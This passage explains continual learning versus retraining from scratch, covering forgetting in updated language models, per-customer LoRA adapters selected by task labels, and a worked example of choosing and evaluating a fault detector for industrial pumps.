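Verwimp and colleagues report that many companies retrain their models from scratch when new data become available or when they detect a change. They cite a 2021 Google white paper that treats continuous training as one of six building blocks for running machine-learning systems. The paper explains how to trigger retraining and release the new model automatically, but implicitly assumes that each model is trained from scratch.

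Retraining lets the operator test a finished model before release, change its design, and leave out data that the operator is no longer allowed to use. Even Monolith keeps a batch-training stage, in which a model makes one pass through historical data after engineers change its architecture. Part of the choice between continual updates and retraining is therefore how often to do each.

The main disadvantage is that the amount of old data keeps growing while each new batch may be small. Starting from the existing model should reduce computation. Verwimp and colleagues cite work by Harun and others that cut training time by a factor of ten with similar performance. They also cite experiments on small datasets in which models that started from old weights generalised less well than models trained from scratch. Whether this happens with large datasets is still unclear.

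Simple updates can make a model worse on older data, as an example in the survey shows. Lazaridou and colleagues trained a language model on news from 1969 to 2017. It did worse on news from 2018 and 2019, partly because of new names and words. Updating it on the new articles lowered perplexity on those two years by 10% but raised it by 5% on earlier years. With every year weighted equally, the updated model was worse than the original.

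### When a reliable label comes with every request

Some products get a task label in normal use. A company's software may identify which customer sent a request from the login. A translation service gets the target language from the user's selection, and a factory may identify the machine type from a serial number. In these cases, withholding the label would make the problem harder for no practical benefit.

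One way to use the label is to keep a large shared network fixed and give each customer a small adapter, a set of extra parameters that only that customer's data can change. For customer k, LoRA replaces a weight matrix W with

W_k = W + B_k A_k

where B_k and A_k are much smaller matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of rank 8 needs 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Adapters for 1,000 customers take up about four times as much space as W, compared with 1,000 times for separate copies.

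In TRACE, one LoRA adapter trained on eight tasks in sequence lost much of what it had learned. If a company trains a separate adapter for each customer and keeps the shared network fixed, training one adapter can't damage the others. The company can also delete a customer's adapter without affecting the rest.

Verwimp and colleagues describe a real speech recognition system, by Dingliwal and others, that adapts to particular users by guiding an existing model with lists of names or specialist words. It became much better at recognising those words, which made up less than 1% of the total, but slightly worse at the rest. If the listed words made up exactly 1%, a loss of only about 0.1 percentage points on all other words would cancel out a gain of 10 points on the listed ones. Knowing the user lets the system load the right list, but it can still become worse at recognising that user's ordinary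 words.

Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or types of work. The organisation would be a reliable label, since it comes with the account. The type of work would be less reliable, because one request can involve several types and the system may have to infer them from the text.

A label can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong. Suppose a shared model is right 90% of the time, the correct adapter raises this to 95%, and the wrong one lowers it to 60%. If the label is wrong for a fraction w of requests, accuracy with adapters is 95 − 35w percent, so the adapters help if w is below 1/7, about 14%. A new customer has no adapter yet, so the shared model also has to work without one.

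Data can still change within a task when the system has the task label. A customer may start selling new products, and a machine may wear out. The customer's label selects the right adapter but doesn't show that the data has changed. Such a system is task-incremental between customers and data-incremental within each one, so its adapters may still need replay or periodic retraining. Monolith has a similar mixture. A user's ID selects an embedding that other users don't share, while one network learns from all users, and no label marks when a user's interests change.

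### Choosing a setup for a fault detector

Suppose a company monitors 400 pumps of eight types. Every ten minutes, each pump sends a short window of vibration data, and a model must decide whether the pump is developing a fault. The company adds a new type of pump about once a year.

| Fact about the data | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Each window includes a serial number that gives the pump type | The model can use the type as a task label in training and in service |
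| Loads change and bearings wear without any record | Within each type, the problem is data-incremental |
| Some types have fewer than ten recorded faults | The types should share most of the model |
| Old pumps remain in service | Tests should cover every type still in use |
| Engineers confirm a fault about two weeks later | Tests should leave at least two weeks between training labels and predictions |

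The company should therefore start with one shared network that also receives the pump type. An adapter for each type is worth trying, but types with few faults may not have enough data to train one. If technicians often move sensors between pumps without updating the records, the recorded type becomes unreliable. A model that doesn't use it would then be safer, and the setup would be data-incremental throughout.

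At 2 kB per window, 400 pumps produce about 21 million windows a year, or 42 GB, which is easy to store and replay. Storing continuous vibration data instead, at 20,000 readings a second per pump and 2 bytes per reading, would take about 505 TB a year. The company could then keep all the confirmed faults and only a sample of normal operation. Sen, Goknil and colleagues (2023) describe an industrial pipeline that similarly learns from new sensor data while replaying selected parts of the old. If faults make up a much larger share of the stored data than they do in service, the predicted probabilities need a correction like Monolith's.

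The company should then compare these versions on the same months of data:

- the current model with no updates
- a rule that repeats the last confirmed label for each pump, to see how much of the score comes from faults that last a long time
- fine-tuning on the newest month
- replay with one shared model that doesn't receive the pump type
- the same model and replay with the type as an extra input
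- a shared network with an adapter for each type
- a separate model for each type
- retraining from scratch on all the stored data

Giving the shared model the type label shows how much the label helps. Comparing that version with the adapters shows whether separate parameters help, and comparing the adapters with the separate models shows how much sharing helps. The updated versions should all get the same amount of computing. Retraining may need more, so the company should report how much computing it used alongside its accuracy.

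Accuracy alone won't settle the choice, because missing a fault and stopping a healthy pump have different costs. *Cross-Asset Knowledge Transfer for Early Fault Detection of Data-Scarce Assets* (2026) gives a simple formula for this. Let R be recall, the share of faulty windows that trigger an alarm, and P be precision, the share of alarms that are correct. For each faulty window, the system raises R/P alarms on average, of which R are correct and R(1 − P)/P are false. If a false alarm costs κ times as much as a missed faulty window, the expected cost per faulty window is

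C(κ) = κ × R(1 − P)/P + (1 − R)

Here is an invented result for two of the versions, with a missed window weighted ten times as heavily as a false alarm (κ = 0.1).

| Version | Precision | Recall | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 80% | 70% | 0.32 |
| Shared model with pump type | 60% | 85% | 0.21 |

The shared model costs about 35% less, even though it raises more false alarms and has a lower F1 score (0.70 against 0.75), a measure that combines precision and recall. The two versions cost the same at κ = 0.38. If checking a pump meant stopping the production line, a false alarm could easily cost more than that, and the separate models would be the better choice.

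The formula treats every window separately, but ten alarms about the same failing pump may lead to only one repair. Before choosing a version, the company should also count how many faults each version detects at least once and measure how long before the breakdown it raises the first alarm.
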